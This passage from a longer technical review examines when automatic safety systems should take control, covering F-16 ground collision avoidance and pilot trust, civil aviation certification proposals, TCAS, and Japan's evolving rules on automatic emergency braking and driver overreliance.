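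The three yearly rounds suggest that acting late is not enough to earn pilots' trust. Trust rose from moderate to very high, but no published account mentions a change to the 1.5-second threshold in those years, and an unchanged threshold cannot explain the rise. Over the same period, pilots heard about more saves, understood the system better and had felt it act more often. Acting late may have allowed trust to grow by keeping pilots from getting annoyed enough to turn the system off before it had saved anyone.

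Even by the third round, about two in three pilots had never experienced an activation. They trusted the system because it had gone long periods without intervening and because they had seen videos of it saving other pilots. Those periods were a fair test of whether the system interferes, but not of whether it will work in an emergency, and the videos showed only successes.

In the first round, some units flew with Auto GCAS off, and pilots turned it off for formation flying and for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another aircraft to inspect it. A sudden 5 g pull-up beside another aircraft could cause a collision no matter how late it came, so timing was probably not the main objection in these cases.

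Lyons reports that by the third round, pilots found the remaining nuisance problem easier to live with because they understood it, could predict it and had some control over the system. They trusted a machine they could refuse, so their trust may not carry over to one without that option.

The test pilots were nevertheless willing to give up much of their control. Koltai and colleagues asked them to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on a scale from 1, where the person does the whole job, to 10, where the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the person. Of those who answered, 64% chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS chose the lowest levels. Experience may have made the others more comfortable with automation, or pilots already comfortable with it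 may have been more likely to spend time on the programme.

### Whether pilots fly lower because of the system

The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots come to believe that Auto GCAS will always save them, or use the chevrons to see how close to the ground they can get, they will use up the margin the system was meant to provide.

Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change the way pilots fly. Two of the three had worked with it for a long time and had been able to watch other pilots. One pilot said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. These pilots were in a position to know, but their reports don't show how common the behaviour is. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of F-16 pilots, three out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 48%.

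The test pilots also disagreed about the chevrons. Those developing the aircraft mostly wanted them off by default, while those testing it for operational use mostly wanted them on. Opponents feared that pilots would treat the chevrons as a gauge and fly more aggressively. Supporters replied that the chevrons let a pilot recover without the automation, which everyone would prefer.

Later evidence shows that pilots do use the chevrons for more than anticipating a recovery. In the first year's interviews, Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. By the third round, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, which means diving at a ground target and firing the aircraft's gun. The pilot must pull out in time while concentrating on the target, and such concentration is one cause of the crashes that Auto GCAS was built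 to prevent. The chevrons could make strafing safer if pilots treat them as a reminder to pull out early, but more dangerous if pilots keep firing until the chevrons have almost met.

Relying on the chevrons carries a further danger, because the display and the automatic recovery depend on the same prediction. Suppose the stored map puts the ground 30 metres too low and a pilot is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s. The aircraft is descending at 100 m/s, so both the chevrons and the recovery will be 0.3 seconds late. A pilot who waits for the chevrons gives up the separate check that judging height by eye would provide.

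Overreliance on the system could lead pilots into dangerous situations more often. If the system prevents 90% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into such situations ten times as often before the number of crashes returned to its old level, so a modest change in flying habits would not cancel the benefit. This assumes that the system works as well in the additional cases as in the original ones, and that pilots do not carry the new habits into flights with the system off or into aircraft without it.

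Koltai and colleagues did find signs of caution. They asked the test pilots to plot their trust in the system, at the start and at the end, against how capable they thought it was. The eleven who did so tended to start well below the line where trust matches capability and to finish slightly below it. The pilots described a healthy scepticism as part of their training. But the graph compares trust with the pilot's own opinion of the system, so a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still appear on the line. Test pilots also train to doubt new equipment, and squadron pilots may be less wary.

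The evidence lacks a record of how low pilots fly. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare pilots who see the chevrons with pilots who do not, measuring the heights they fly, their trust, sense of risk, confidence at low altitude and attitudes to safety. No such comparison appears in any of the yearly rounds.

### Pilots' views of a system for avoiding other aircraft

The Air Force has also flight-tested an Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control if two of them are about to collide. Researchers gave 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots a written description of the system and asked what would be the biggest barrier to trusting it. The F-16 pilots came from nine units and averaged 836 flight hours, and the F-22 pilots came from two units and averaged 372. The questions were part of longer interviews about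 ground collision avoidance, and the number of F-16 pilots is the same as in the second yearly round.

Interference was a leading concern in both groups. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to other aircraft in formation, during damage checks and in practice dogfights, and they did not want the system to stop them. F-22 pilots also feared that an automatic manoeuvre could put them at a disadvantage in combat. F-16 pilots often mentioned reliability and the data connections between aircraft. Some pilots worried that in close formation the system might steer them away from one aircraft and into another.

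These objections reflect a difference between avoiding the ground and avoiding another aircraft. The ground is fixed, and a fighter can almost always escape it by climbing, but another aircraft can turn at any moment, so no direction is always safe. If two aircraft are flying side by side, 30 metres apart, and one accelerates sideways towards the other at 5 g, or about 49 m/s², it will close the gap in √(2 × 30/49), or about 1.1 seconds. A system with a 1.5-second threshold that was designed for this worst case would intervene in every such formation. One that projected the neighbour's current course would avoid these interventions, but could miss a sudden turn.

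A data link eases this problem by letting aircraft with the same system exchange information, which reduces each one's uncertainty about the other. This is why pilots asked about the data links and about aircraft without the system. Waiting longer also reduces the uncertainty, but it leaves less time to move two fast aircraft apart.

The pilots saw value in automatic collision avoidance as a last-ditch manoeuvre when a collision was otherwise certain, provided that it was very reliable and rarely interfered. They were mostly concerned with whether it would work and whether it would get in the way, and less with the machine making the decision. When the researchers asked the same pilots about a robotic wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly with them and follow their orders, the lack of a human decision-maker was one of their chief concerns.

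All these answers came from pilots who had read about the system but not flown with it, and such opinions can change quickly. After the interviews, an expert showed some of the pilots a video of a successful test in which two aircraft passed each other at high speed and close range. The researchers noticed an almost immediate effect on these pilots' trust but did not measure it.

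## Ground and traffic collision avoidance in civil aircraft

General aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft, made up 62% of civil flying hours in the United States from 2000 to 2019 and over 95% of the deaths. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) estimate that an automatic ground-avoidance system could prevent about a quarter of fatal general aviation accidents. No such system was available for small aircraft when they wrote. A manufacturer could not copy the F-16's system unchanged, which acts with about 1.5 seconds left, because small aircraft and their pilots are different.

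*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) is a roadmap for certifying such a system in single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored and published the roadmap, but it is not FAA policy. Blackbird Aerospace, a company whose team included test pilots and engineers from the F-16 and F-35 programmes, produced it.

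### Why the fighter's threshold does not carry over

Certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g, while the F-16's recovery pulls 5 g. A weaker pull-up loses more height, so it has to start earlier. By the same formula as for the F-16, a light aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 60 m/s loses about 46 metres in a 2 g pull-up and 24 metres in a 3 g one. It is descending at 30 m/s, so the 2 g recovery must begin about 0.7 seconds sooner.

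Those 0.7 seconds also affect whether pilots accept the system. A Cessna 172 can withstand 3.8 g, so a frightened pilot can pull harder than the autopilot and will see that the recovery could have started later. LeClair and colleagues note that an automatic recovery should therefore use nearly the same force as a pilot would. An F-16 autopilot can pull that hard, but a certified civil one often cannot.

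Small aircraft also climb poorly and may have to turn away from high ground. An aircraft flying level at 50 m/s and banking at 35 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 360 metres. If a long ridge is straight ahead and the aircraft cannot climb over it, the turn must start about seven seconds before the aircraft would reach the ridge, plus the time needed to roll into the bank.

NASA's experimental system for small aircraft predicts three escape manoeuvres at once: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It acts only when the last one still available is about to stop working. Having three options lets a weak autopilot wait longer than it could with a single pull-up. LeClair and colleagues found in flight tests that a system with several escapes available may need much less force than engineers had thought.

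The pilots also differ. The F-16's threshold came from test pilots who knew they were diving at the ground, whereas a private pilot who has flown into cloud may be disoriented and have little training in recovering. This difference affects what should happen after the automatic recovery. The F-16 system immediately returns control to the pilot, but LeClair and colleagues recommend that a civil autopilot normally stay engaged and keep climbing in the direction it has reached. They advise against levelling off, which could send the aircraft back towards the same hill.

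### A scale of available reaction time

The roadmap measures danger by available reaction time, the seconds left before a specified recovery maneuver would no longer clear the ground. Its scale comes from US Air Force flight testing.

| Available reaction time | How flight-test crews treat it |
|---|---|
| More than 8 s | Low risk, routine |
| 4 to 8 s | Risk not substantially higher |
| 2.5 to 4 s | Medium risk |
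| 1.5 to 2.5 s | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 s | Only with a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery |

"High risk" on this scale assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the ground. LeClair and colleagues warn that nobody has validated these probabilities statistically, and that the scale describes attentive crews in deliberate manoeuvres, who have trained to keep their reaction times short. The scale's lowest boundary, 1.5 seconds, matches the F-16's threshold, but both numbers come from Air Force flight testing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 1.5 seconds is right for anyone else.

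For a civil pilot who is unaware of the danger and disoriented, LeClair and colleagues judge an activation with 4 to 10 seconds left to be acceptable. The weaker autopilot cannot explain the longer time, because available reaction time runs out when the planned recovery must start, and so already allows for a weak pull-up. The justification has to come from the pilot, and they offer three comparisons:

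- Highly trained test pilots reach medium risk between 4 and 2.5 seconds.
- A reasonably alert airline pilot takes about five seconds to respond to an instruction to avoid another aircraft.
- Existing ground warnings allow 4 to 9 seconds or more for an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute.

These comparisons suggest that an ordinary pilot with four seconds left probably cannot escape unaided, so an automatic recovery at that point takes little away from the pilot. They support the upper end of the range less well. Test crews regard ten seconds as routine, and a private pilot deliberately flying low along a valley might well find a recovery at that point unnecessary. The range is also based on flight-test observations that LeClair and colleagues call limited.

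Ten seconds is still late compared with many existing warnings. Standards for ground warning systems define their margins partly by height, which makes warnings come very early in shallow descents. In cruise, a system must warn before the aircraft comes within 200 feet of the ground, with three seconds added for the pilot to react. At 2,000 feet per minute, an aircraft descends 200 feet in six seconds, so the warning comes nine seconds before the last moment to pull up. At 250 feet per minute, the same descent takes 48 seconds, so the warning must come 51 seconds before that moment. Few pilots in a gentle descent would think they were in danger that early.

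Pilots often ignore such warnings or switch them off, and LeClair and colleagues conclude that an automatic system must produce fewer unnecessary alerts than current systems. They recommend against spoken cautions before the system activates because these annoy pilots further.

Better information may prevent many crashes before any system has to act. Viola (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, credited displays that show pilots the surrounding terrain with cutting general aviation's rate of fatal terrain crashes by about 80%. The FAA achieved this by allowing the equipment rather than requiring it. LeClair and colleagues consider the remaining rate unacceptably high. A display leaves the pilot far more time than a last-second recovery does, but it cannot help a pilot who is incapacitated or not looking at it.

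### How often the system has to succeed

LeClair and colleagues propose comparing a ground collision avoidance system with an average pilot who has the same time left to act. Regulators usually ask how often a device may fail in normal flight, but this system acts only when the aircraft is already in danger, and even an imperfect system may then be better than none.

If the system acts at a point where one average pilot in 1,000 would hit the ground, it must fail in fewer than one activation in 1,000 to pass. The published wording is looser. It requires the system's probability of success to exceed the pilot's probability of a catastrophe, so in this example a system that failed 99% of the time would satisfy it. The surrounding explanation makes clear that the system should fail less often than the pilot would.

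The result depends on when the system acts and which pilot it is compared with. If the system waits longer, the average pilot becomes more likely to crash, which makes the standard easier to meet, although the system also becomes less likely to succeed. An unconscious pilot would crash every time, so almost any system would be an improvement.

A comparison of individual activations does not count the crashes that a system causes when there was no danger. For these, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio, which engineers developed for systems that avoid other aircraft:

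risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it tries and fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without the system

A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. If 100 crashes would happen without the system and 18 happen with it (10 it cannot prevent, 5 it fails to prevent and 3 it causes), the ratio is 0.18.

The ratio gives every crash equal weight, but regulators do not. LeClair and colleagues argue that failing to rescue someone who was about to crash is more tolerable than causing a crash in a flight that was going well. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as proof that preventing collisions is not enough to justify a safety system. They therefore propose stricter limits on erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, of one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 in cruise. For nuisance activations, the goal is one per 1,000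 hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, but they accept up to one per 10 hours in continuous flight at 500 feet.

### Two evaluations of the same NASA design

Blackbird installed NASA's system in a research aircraft with a commercially available autopilot and flew it 53 times, for a total of 61.3 hours. The flights included cruising, flying at 500 feet and operating around airports. They also recreated real accidents, and the system avoided the ground in these recreations. LeClair and colleagues describe the result as "low nuisance" but give no nuisance rate. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

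The flying time was too short to test the proposed limits. Even if there had been no nuisance activations in 61.3 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one in 20 hours, at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. The test pilots did judge some activations to be nuisances, and all of these met the existing standard for ground warnings, which only forbids very early alerts.

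Hook and colleagues, at the University of Tulsa, analyzed far more flight time. They ran NASA's software on recorded tracks of Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California from January to April 2021 to see when it would have taken over. The tracks covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. None of the flights ended in a collision, yet the software would have acted at least once in 34% of the segments. It commanded 6,757 recoveries, about two an hour. At that rate, Blackbird's pilots would have experienced more than 120 recoveries.

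The kind of flying probably explains much of the gap. Most of the unrequired activations happened near runways, where an aircraft has to approach the ground. The software suppresses recoveries inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, switching this suppression off nearly doubled the number of activations, from 1,819 to 3,482. But the rectangles were too narrow, so student pilots practising repeated landings often triggered the system just before entering one, and could do so again on each circuit. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing recoveries within a set distance of a runway instead.

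The recorded tracks also exaggerated the problem. They gave each aircraft's position at most once a second and did not include its bank angle, which Hook and colleagues had to estimate without allowing for wind. Position errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it. Some activations were justified, such as when one pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway.

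Poor data cannot be the whole explanation, because the system also acted too early in a separate set of simulations. Hook and colleagues flew a simulated Cessna towards the ground in 64,493 situations. The system acted in 49,804 of them and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those, but most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the intended 50 feet. Hook and colleagues suggest that two errors may have contributed. The predicted escape paths ran lower than the simulated aircraft flew, and the compressed terrain map put the ground about 15 feet too high in most places. Both errors make crashes less likely but nuisance activations more likely.

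The two teams also tested different versions of the software, and neither evaluation shows how much this affected the results. Running Blackbird's recorded flights through the version tested in Tulsa would separate the effect of the software from the effect of the flying. Until someone does this, the 34% figure applies better to training flights near an airport than to cruising, and Blackbird's flights show only that trained test pilots found one version tolerable for 61 hours.

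The 98.45% success rate should also be interpreted with some caution. Hook and colleagues built their own recovery autopilot and allowed it to pull up to 3.42 g, well above what certified autopilots generally command. Many of the failures happened in mountains at speeds close to the stall, where the aircraft had little power or lift to spare. Under the roadmap's proposed test, a 1.55% failure rate would be good enough only if the average pilot would have crashed more often with the same time left, but the simulations did not include a pilot for comparison.

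### Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners have long carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to work out whether one of them is on a collision course. If so, it gives the pilot an instruction, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or keep the current vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that their advisories are in opposite directions. Advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest and are timed to allow the pilot five seconds to respond.

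The instruction comes early enough for the pilot to respond and then manoeuvre gently. Suppose a pilot in level flight is told to climb 25 seconds before the aircraft passes closest to another. After five seconds, the pilot pulls up with an extra quarter of a g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. It gains about 140 metres by the closest point. If the instruction comes 15 seconds before that point, the aircraft gains 64 metres, or 26 if the pilot takes ten seconds to respond instead of five.

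*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, says that pilots often do not respond to TCAS instructions exactly as expected, which reduces the system's safety benefit. It proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft follows the instructions automatically. Airbus has already developed and certified such a connection, which LeClair and colleagues treat as a precedent for letting a ground collision system command an autopilot.

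A designer can use the time that automation saves either to gain more distance or to delay the instruction. If the autopilot responds after one second, an instruction at 15 seconds gains 95 metres instead of 64. Alternatively, the system could wait until 11 seconds and still gain 64 metres. Waiting would spare crews some unnecessary manoeuvres, but a pilot whose autopilot then failed to respond would have almost no chance of making up for it.

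### The low-speed alert on Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. It had become too slow on the approach, and a low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the alert came too late to be effective.

The eleven seconds were the time to impact, so they can't be counted as low risk on the flight-test scale, which rates available reaction time. In *Response Timing*, a NASA paper prompted by the accident, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw divide the time needed for a recovery into four parts: the system generates the alert, the crew recognises it and acts, the equipment responds, and the aircraft changes its speed and path. The equipment's response can be the slowest part. An engine expert told them that large jet engines could take more than 30 seconds to build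 up power in some cases.

If the crew took three seconds to respond, the engines another six and the aircraft another three (invented but modest figures), recovery would take 12 seconds from the alert. An alert with 11 seconds left would come one second too late unless the crew responded in two seconds. Haworth and colleagues say that an alert that comes too late has much the same effect as no alert.

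They want designers to measure how long crews take to respond and to allow enough time for the slowest 5%. An alert timed for the average crew would give roughly half of crews too little time. They also criticise the "average pilot" in older FAA rules as ambiguous, and the roadmap for ground collision avoidance relies on the same concept. The objection matters less there because the autopilot flies the recovery, so a slow pilot does not have to do anything. It applies fully when the automation is wrong and the pilot has to stop it.

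### Detecting and cancelling an erroneous activation

LeClair and colleagues trace erroneous activations to faults such as a bad terrain map or a wrong prediction of the aircraft's path. Nearly all the serious problems engineers first found in the military systems came from inaccurate, corrupted or incomplete maps.

The first protection is to limit what a faulty system can do. The collision system would send requests to a separate autopilot, which would carry them out only at its normal rates. A false alarm could therefore cause an unwanted climb or turn, but could not move the controls to their limits. The autopilot's weakness means that recoveries must start early, but it also gives the pilot more time to correct a false alarm than a violent manoeuvre would.

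The pilot would then have to notice the activation, judge whether it was false and, if so, cancel it. The roadmap calls for a warning in the pilot's main field of view and a distinctive sound, so that nobody mistakes a recovery for an ordinary change of autopilot mode. The pilot could take over at once with the usual disconnect button or, on some aircraft, by overpowering the autopilot. The flight manual would contain a procedure for false activations.

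The proposed limit for dangerous erroneous activations in cruise is one per 100,000 flight hours. American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, and Hook and colleagues estimate that a ground collision system could prevent up to 26% of these, or about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. If the system reached the limit and every uncancelled activation ended in a crash, pilots would have to cancel about three-quarters of the activations to keep the number of fatal accidents from rising. This calculation is pessimistic, because many uncancelled climbs would end harmlessly, but it shows that the limit is safe only if the pilot can step in.

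LeClair and colleagues took the limit from the rules for TCAS, where a false instruction normally reaches the pilot before the aircraft moves. When an automatic ground recovery triggers falsely, the pilot has to undo a manoeuvre that has already begun.

In clear daylight, a pilot can see whether there is a hill ahead, and LeClair and colleagues think that pilots would probably respond correctly to an erroneous activation, even at fairly low altitude. In cloud, the pilot cannot see the terrain and has to check the aircraft's position and height against other instruments and charts, which takes time and reduces the safety margin. Some of those instruments may use the same satellite position or terrain map as the faulty system, and would then show the same error. For these reasons, the roadmap raises the severity of an erroneous activation from "major" to "hazardous" in cloud, at night or near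 the ground, and states that it could end in a catastrophe.

Recoveries are also most likely to be genuine in cloud, because pilots who cannot see the ground are more likely to fly into it. If the system acts with four seconds left and the pilot disconnects it immediately, a five-second instrument check will take too long. Letting the autopilot continue during the check would usually be safer, since most recoveries lead upwards, although a false turn in a narrow valley could cause a collision. To discourage pilots from cancelling a genuine recovery, LeClair and colleagues want the warning to stay on after a disconnection for as long as the system still detects the terrain ahead.

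## Japan's rule that cars brake by themselves only when a crash cannot be avoided

Japan's transport ministry issued a guideline in December 2002 that let a car brake by itself only once neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash. The ministry feared that drivers would otherwise leave the braking to the car, whereas aircraft designers delay automatic recovery mainly to avoid annoying the pilot. The guideline and its commentary appear in the ministry's *先進安全自動車（ＡＳＶ）推進計画 報告書* (2006), a report on the safer-vehicle programme that the government had run with carmakers and academics since 1991.

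During drafting, some participants wanted the guideline to guarantee a certain reduction in harm, which they thought would make the public more willing to accept the technology. The drafters prioritized preventing overreliance and treated the guideline as a first stage.

### The test for an unavoidable crash

The car has to work out two last avoidance points, much as in the worked example of the stopped car.

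- **Braking limit:** engineers measure the model's shortest stopping distance on a dry, level road and derive its average deceleration. This gives the latest time to collision at which full braking still works, for each closing speed.
- **Steering limit:** this is the time the car needs to move sideways by 40% of its own width. The ministry took the 40% from offset crash tests, in which that share of the car's front hits a barrier. For cars, manufacturers could simply use 0.6 seconds, a figure the ministry derived from published driving tests.

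The system compares the time to collision with the smaller of the two limits. Once the time falls below that limit, the car must brake immediately, at 5 m/s² or more. According to the commentary, it must not brake sooner. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², the steering limit is the smaller one above about 35 km/h, so in most serious cases the car was not allowed to brake until 0.6 seconds before impact.

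Both limits were based on a driver who reacts perfectly. The rule therefore treated many crashes as avoidable when no real driver could still have escaped them, and the car did not brake until later. Manufacturers could adjust the limits for a wet road, a slope or a heavy load if the car detected one, but not for a driver who was slow to react.

Once braking had begun, the driver could not cancel it by pressing the accelerator, turning the wheel or switching the system off as long as the car still met the conditions for braking. The ministry saw no need for a handover because the system acted only when a crash was certain. That reasoning holds only if the car has judged the situation correctly. If the car braked by mistake, the driver could not switch the braking off.

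The late trigger did limit the harm from such errors. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for an object that isn't there, then releases the brakes on passing the spot. It loses about 3 m/s if it starts braking when the spot is 0.6 seconds away at its initial speed, and about 9 m/s if it starts at 1.4 seconds.

### The argument from overreliance and its cost

The ministry reasoned that a driver who waits for the car to brake will crash every time, even when the system works perfectly, and that nobody would choose to drive that way. It concluded that drivers are unlikely to depend too much on a system that only makes crashes less severe.

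Because the rule delayed braking, cars hit obstacles at higher speeds. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 60 km/h and starts braking 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit, at the required minimum of 5 m/s², still hits it at 48 km/h. The braking removes about a third of the crash energy. If the car had started braking equally hard two seconds before it would otherwise hit, it would have stopped in time.

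The argument is also incomplete, because activations are so rare that most drivers form their expectations from advertisements, salespeople and the product's name rather than from a crash.

The second reason to wait was sensor reliability. In *Automated Emergency Brake Systems*, a study for the European Commission, Grover, Knight and colleagues (2008) judged that braking only when a crash is inevitable brings smaller benefits but less risk, because sensors are likely to be more reliable very close to the obstacle. They considered the Japanese guideline a suitable model for Europe if regulators changed some of its limits.

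### How experiments on dependence moved the limit

In the years after 2001, the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested when drivers start to depend on automatic braking. In a simulator, drivers approached a stationary obstacle at 30, 60 or 90 km/h, and the researchers varied the distance at which the car braked by itself. Under some settings, drivers changed their own braking and steering considerably. But when the system started braking less than 1.2 seconds before impact at 30 km/h, 1.7 seconds at 60 or 2.2 seconds at 90, every driver braked before it did.

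The institute also had people drive a real car at a foam obstacle at 60 km/h. When the car slowed itself at an average of 0.4 g or less, drivers felt little discomfort and used the system at least 40% of the time. They never used it when the braking was a steady 0.6 g or more, but they used it more at 0.6 g if the braking built up gradually.

These results suggest that late, hard braking could prevent overreliance whether or not it stops the car in time, because it gives drivers little reason to wait for the system. If so, a crash is not needed to deter them from relying on it.

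The ministry accepted half of this. Its revised guideline of December 2005 allowed a car to start braking at the point where almost all drivers would already have acted in normal driving. For braking, it put this point at

T = 0.0167 × V + 1.00

where T is the time to collision in seconds and V the closing speed in km/h. For steering it used 1.4 seconds. The smaller value again decides, which means 1.4 seconds at any closing speed above 24 km/h. At 60 and 90 km/h this is later than the times at which every driver in the simulator had braked first. At 30 km/h it is 0.2 seconds earlier, so the simulator results give no such assurance there.

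Full braking at 8 m/s², starting 1.4 seconds before a predicted crash, can stop a car travelling at up to about 80 km/h. The ministry recognised that such a system would avoid crashes without the driver's help and feared that drivers would then rely on it. It therefore told manufacturers to design braking in the new, earlier zone so that it did not invite overreliance, but it set no limit on the braking force. It would accept an avoided crash if the driver could see another reason for it, such as an uphill road or their own braking.

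### The proposal to brake earlier at high speed

A car travelling at 100 km/h that starts braking at 5 m/s² when it is 1.4 seconds from a stationary obstacle still hits it at 70 km/h. Sawada, Hirose and colleagues (2008) argued in *衝突被害軽減ブレーキシステムの評価に関する研究*, a study of how to evaluate these brakes, that this was needlessly late. The limit is the same at every speed because it is based on the time a driver needs to steer around the obstacle, but on a busy motorway there may be no free lane to steer into.

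They first had passengers in a real car rate decelerations from 2.5 to 5.5 m/s². From about 4.5 m/s² upwards, the passengers found the braking strongly unpleasant. Sawada and colleagues reasoned that drivers would not come to depend on a system that always braked at 5 m/s², provided it still left a small crash for the driver to prevent. They chose a remaining impact speed of 15 km/h, which gives a trigger time of

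T = (v² − v_c²)/(2av)

where v is the car's speed, v_c the remaining impact speed and a the deceleration, all in metres and seconds.

At 100 km/h this formula puts the trigger at 2.7 seconds, and drivers in a simulator said they would depend somewhat on the system. Sawada and colleagues then tried five trigger times at 80 km/h and five at 100 km/h, spaced evenly between the steering and braking values in the ministry's revised guideline. Eight people drove each condition five times with the system and five times without it. They rated how much they depended on the system, and the researchers measured how hard the car slowed in each run.

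The ratings rose only slightly as the trigger moved earlier, so Sawada and colleagues relied on the measurements of braking instead. With the earlier triggers, some participants' average deceleration fell below 5 m/s². The researchers took this as a sign that the automatic braking was stronger than the driver's own and that drivers could come to depend on it. The earliest trigger times without this sign were 1.63 seconds at 80 km/h and 2.04 seconds at 100 km/h.

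The table gives the impact speed with a stationary obstacle under each rule, for constant braking at 5 m/s².

| Approach speed | 2002 guideline (0.6 s) | 2005 limit (1.4 s) | 2008 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 48 km/h | 24 km/h | 15 km/h (1.56 s) |
| 80 km/h | 68 km/h | 49 km/h | 41 km/h (1.63 s) |
| 100 km/h | 89 km/h | 70 km/h | 51 km/h (2.04 s) |

The gain at 100 km/h matters because it brings the impact below 55 km/h, the speed of the standard frontal crash test. The evidence on dependence is much weaker than the evidence on speed because it comes from eight people in a simulator who all expected an obstacle. Their responses can show how drivers react to a trigger in one experiment, but not what habits drivers form over years of ownership.

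### From softened crashes to no-collision tests

The ministry made the same two-line scheme binding for heavy vehicles. Annex 113 of its vehicle regulations, *衝突被害軽減制動制御装置の技術基準* (2013), covered trucks over 8 tonnes, the tractor units of articulated lorries over 13 tonnes, and buses over 5 tonnes without standing passengers. It set the steering limit at 0.8 seconds because heavy vehicles swerve more slowly. It based the braking limit on either the vehicle's measured stopping distance or an assumed deceleration of 5.88 m/s².

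Below the smaller limit, the vehicle had to brake at an average of at least 3.3 m/s² or reach a peak of at least 4.0 m/s². It could start braking earlier, but no more than about 1.6 seconds before impact unless it could measure how far it overlapped the obstacle. Unlike the 2002 guideline, the annex explicitly gave priority to a driver who braked harder than the system.

The official test shows that the rule required little braking. A loaded vehicle approached a stationary target at up to 80 km/h while the driver kept a foot on the accelerator, and the run continued until the vehicle reached the target. To pass, the vehicle had to brake at the right moment and hard enough. At 80 km/h, braking at an average of 3.3 m/s² from 0.8 seconds before impact reduces the impact speed to 70 km/h.

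The ministry deleted Annex 113 on 12 November 2013, the month Japan adopted UN Regulation 131, the international rule for heavy vehicles. Hirose and Kubota, the second of whom worked at the ministry, describe the change in *ドライバモデルを適用した衝突被害軽減ブレーキシステムに関する研究*. The UN rule bans emergency braking more than 3.0 seconds before a collision, and they say this is to prevent overreliance, the same reason given in 2002.

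The new limit, however, allowed a truck to brake early enough to avoid a crash at 80 km/h. A truck that can brake at 5.88 m/s² must start braking 1.9 seconds before the predicted impact to stop from that speed, which the old limit of 1.6 seconds ruled out. Manufacturers still did not have to avoid the crash, because Regulation 131 required a speed reduction of only 10 km/h against a stationary vehicle in its first stage and 20 km/h in its second.

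By 2008, according to Grover and colleagues, some cars on sale could already avoid collisions in slow traffic. In *Development of Improvements to Driver Assistance System “EyeSight”*, Usui, Nomura and colleagues (2017) write that Subaru's system is meant to reduce the damage or, if conditions allow, prevent the collision. The ministry still worried about overreliance, and according to *先進安全自動車（ＡＳＶ）推進計画 報告書* (2016), its programme was still drawing up ways to design against it.

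In January 2017, UN experts began work on a rule for cars at Japan's proposal, with Japan and the European Commission sharing the chair. The result was UN Regulation 152, agreed in June 2019. That same month, the Japanese government adopted emergency measures to protect small children and address crashes involving elderly drivers, and it cited them when it made the braking systems compulsory. The ministry's *乗用車等の衝突被害軽減ブレーキに関する保安基準（概要）*, a summary of the new requirements, lists three main tests, and a car passes each one only if it does not collide:

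- at 40 km/h towards a stationary car;
- at 60 km/h towards a car moving at 20 km/h;
- at 30 km/h towards a dummy the size of a six-year-old, crossing at 5 km/h.

The requirement took effect for new Japanese models in November 2021 and for models already in production in December 2025. The dates for imported cars are July 2024 for new models and July 2026 for those already in production. Very small trucks have until September 2027.

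The rule's principle changed more than its timing. In both tests with cars, the closing speed is 40 km/h, so full braking at 8 m/s² must begin at least 0.69 seconds before the predicted impact to avoid a collision. A car built to the 2002 rule would have waited until 0.6 seconds and hit at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. The 1.4 seconds allowed since 2005 were already more than enough to pass. The obstacle had been the instruction to keep drivers from relying on the system to stop the car completely.

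At the speeds where most drivers might experience automatic braking, the new rule therefore no longer follows the original argument against overreliance, since drivers may now see the car prevent a crash completely. The tests require nothing comparable at 100 km/h, so a driver who has seen the brakes work in town cannot rely on that experience to predict what they will do on a motorway.

### Whether a driver can use 0.8 seconds

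Regulation 152 requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for another vehicle. The same figure appears in the Japanese guidelines and in Annex 113. The ministry's programme adopted it in 2001 as the time a driver takes to react to a warning. Under the 2002 guideline, the signal could come earlier than 0.8 seconds before braking but not later. The ministry called the signal a "notice" because it also told the driver that the brakes were about to act.

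An alert driver can just about react in the time between a warning and automatic braking. Sawada and colleagues made an obstacle appear suddenly in front of nine drivers in a simulator and sounded a warning 2.2 seconds before impact, 0.8 seconds before the 1.4-second limit for automatic braking. The drivers began to brake 0.5 to 0.7 seconds after the warning, slightly before the automatic brakes would have started, and they braked harder than the system. The sound helped them notice the danger about 0.05 seconds sooner but did not make them move their foot faster.

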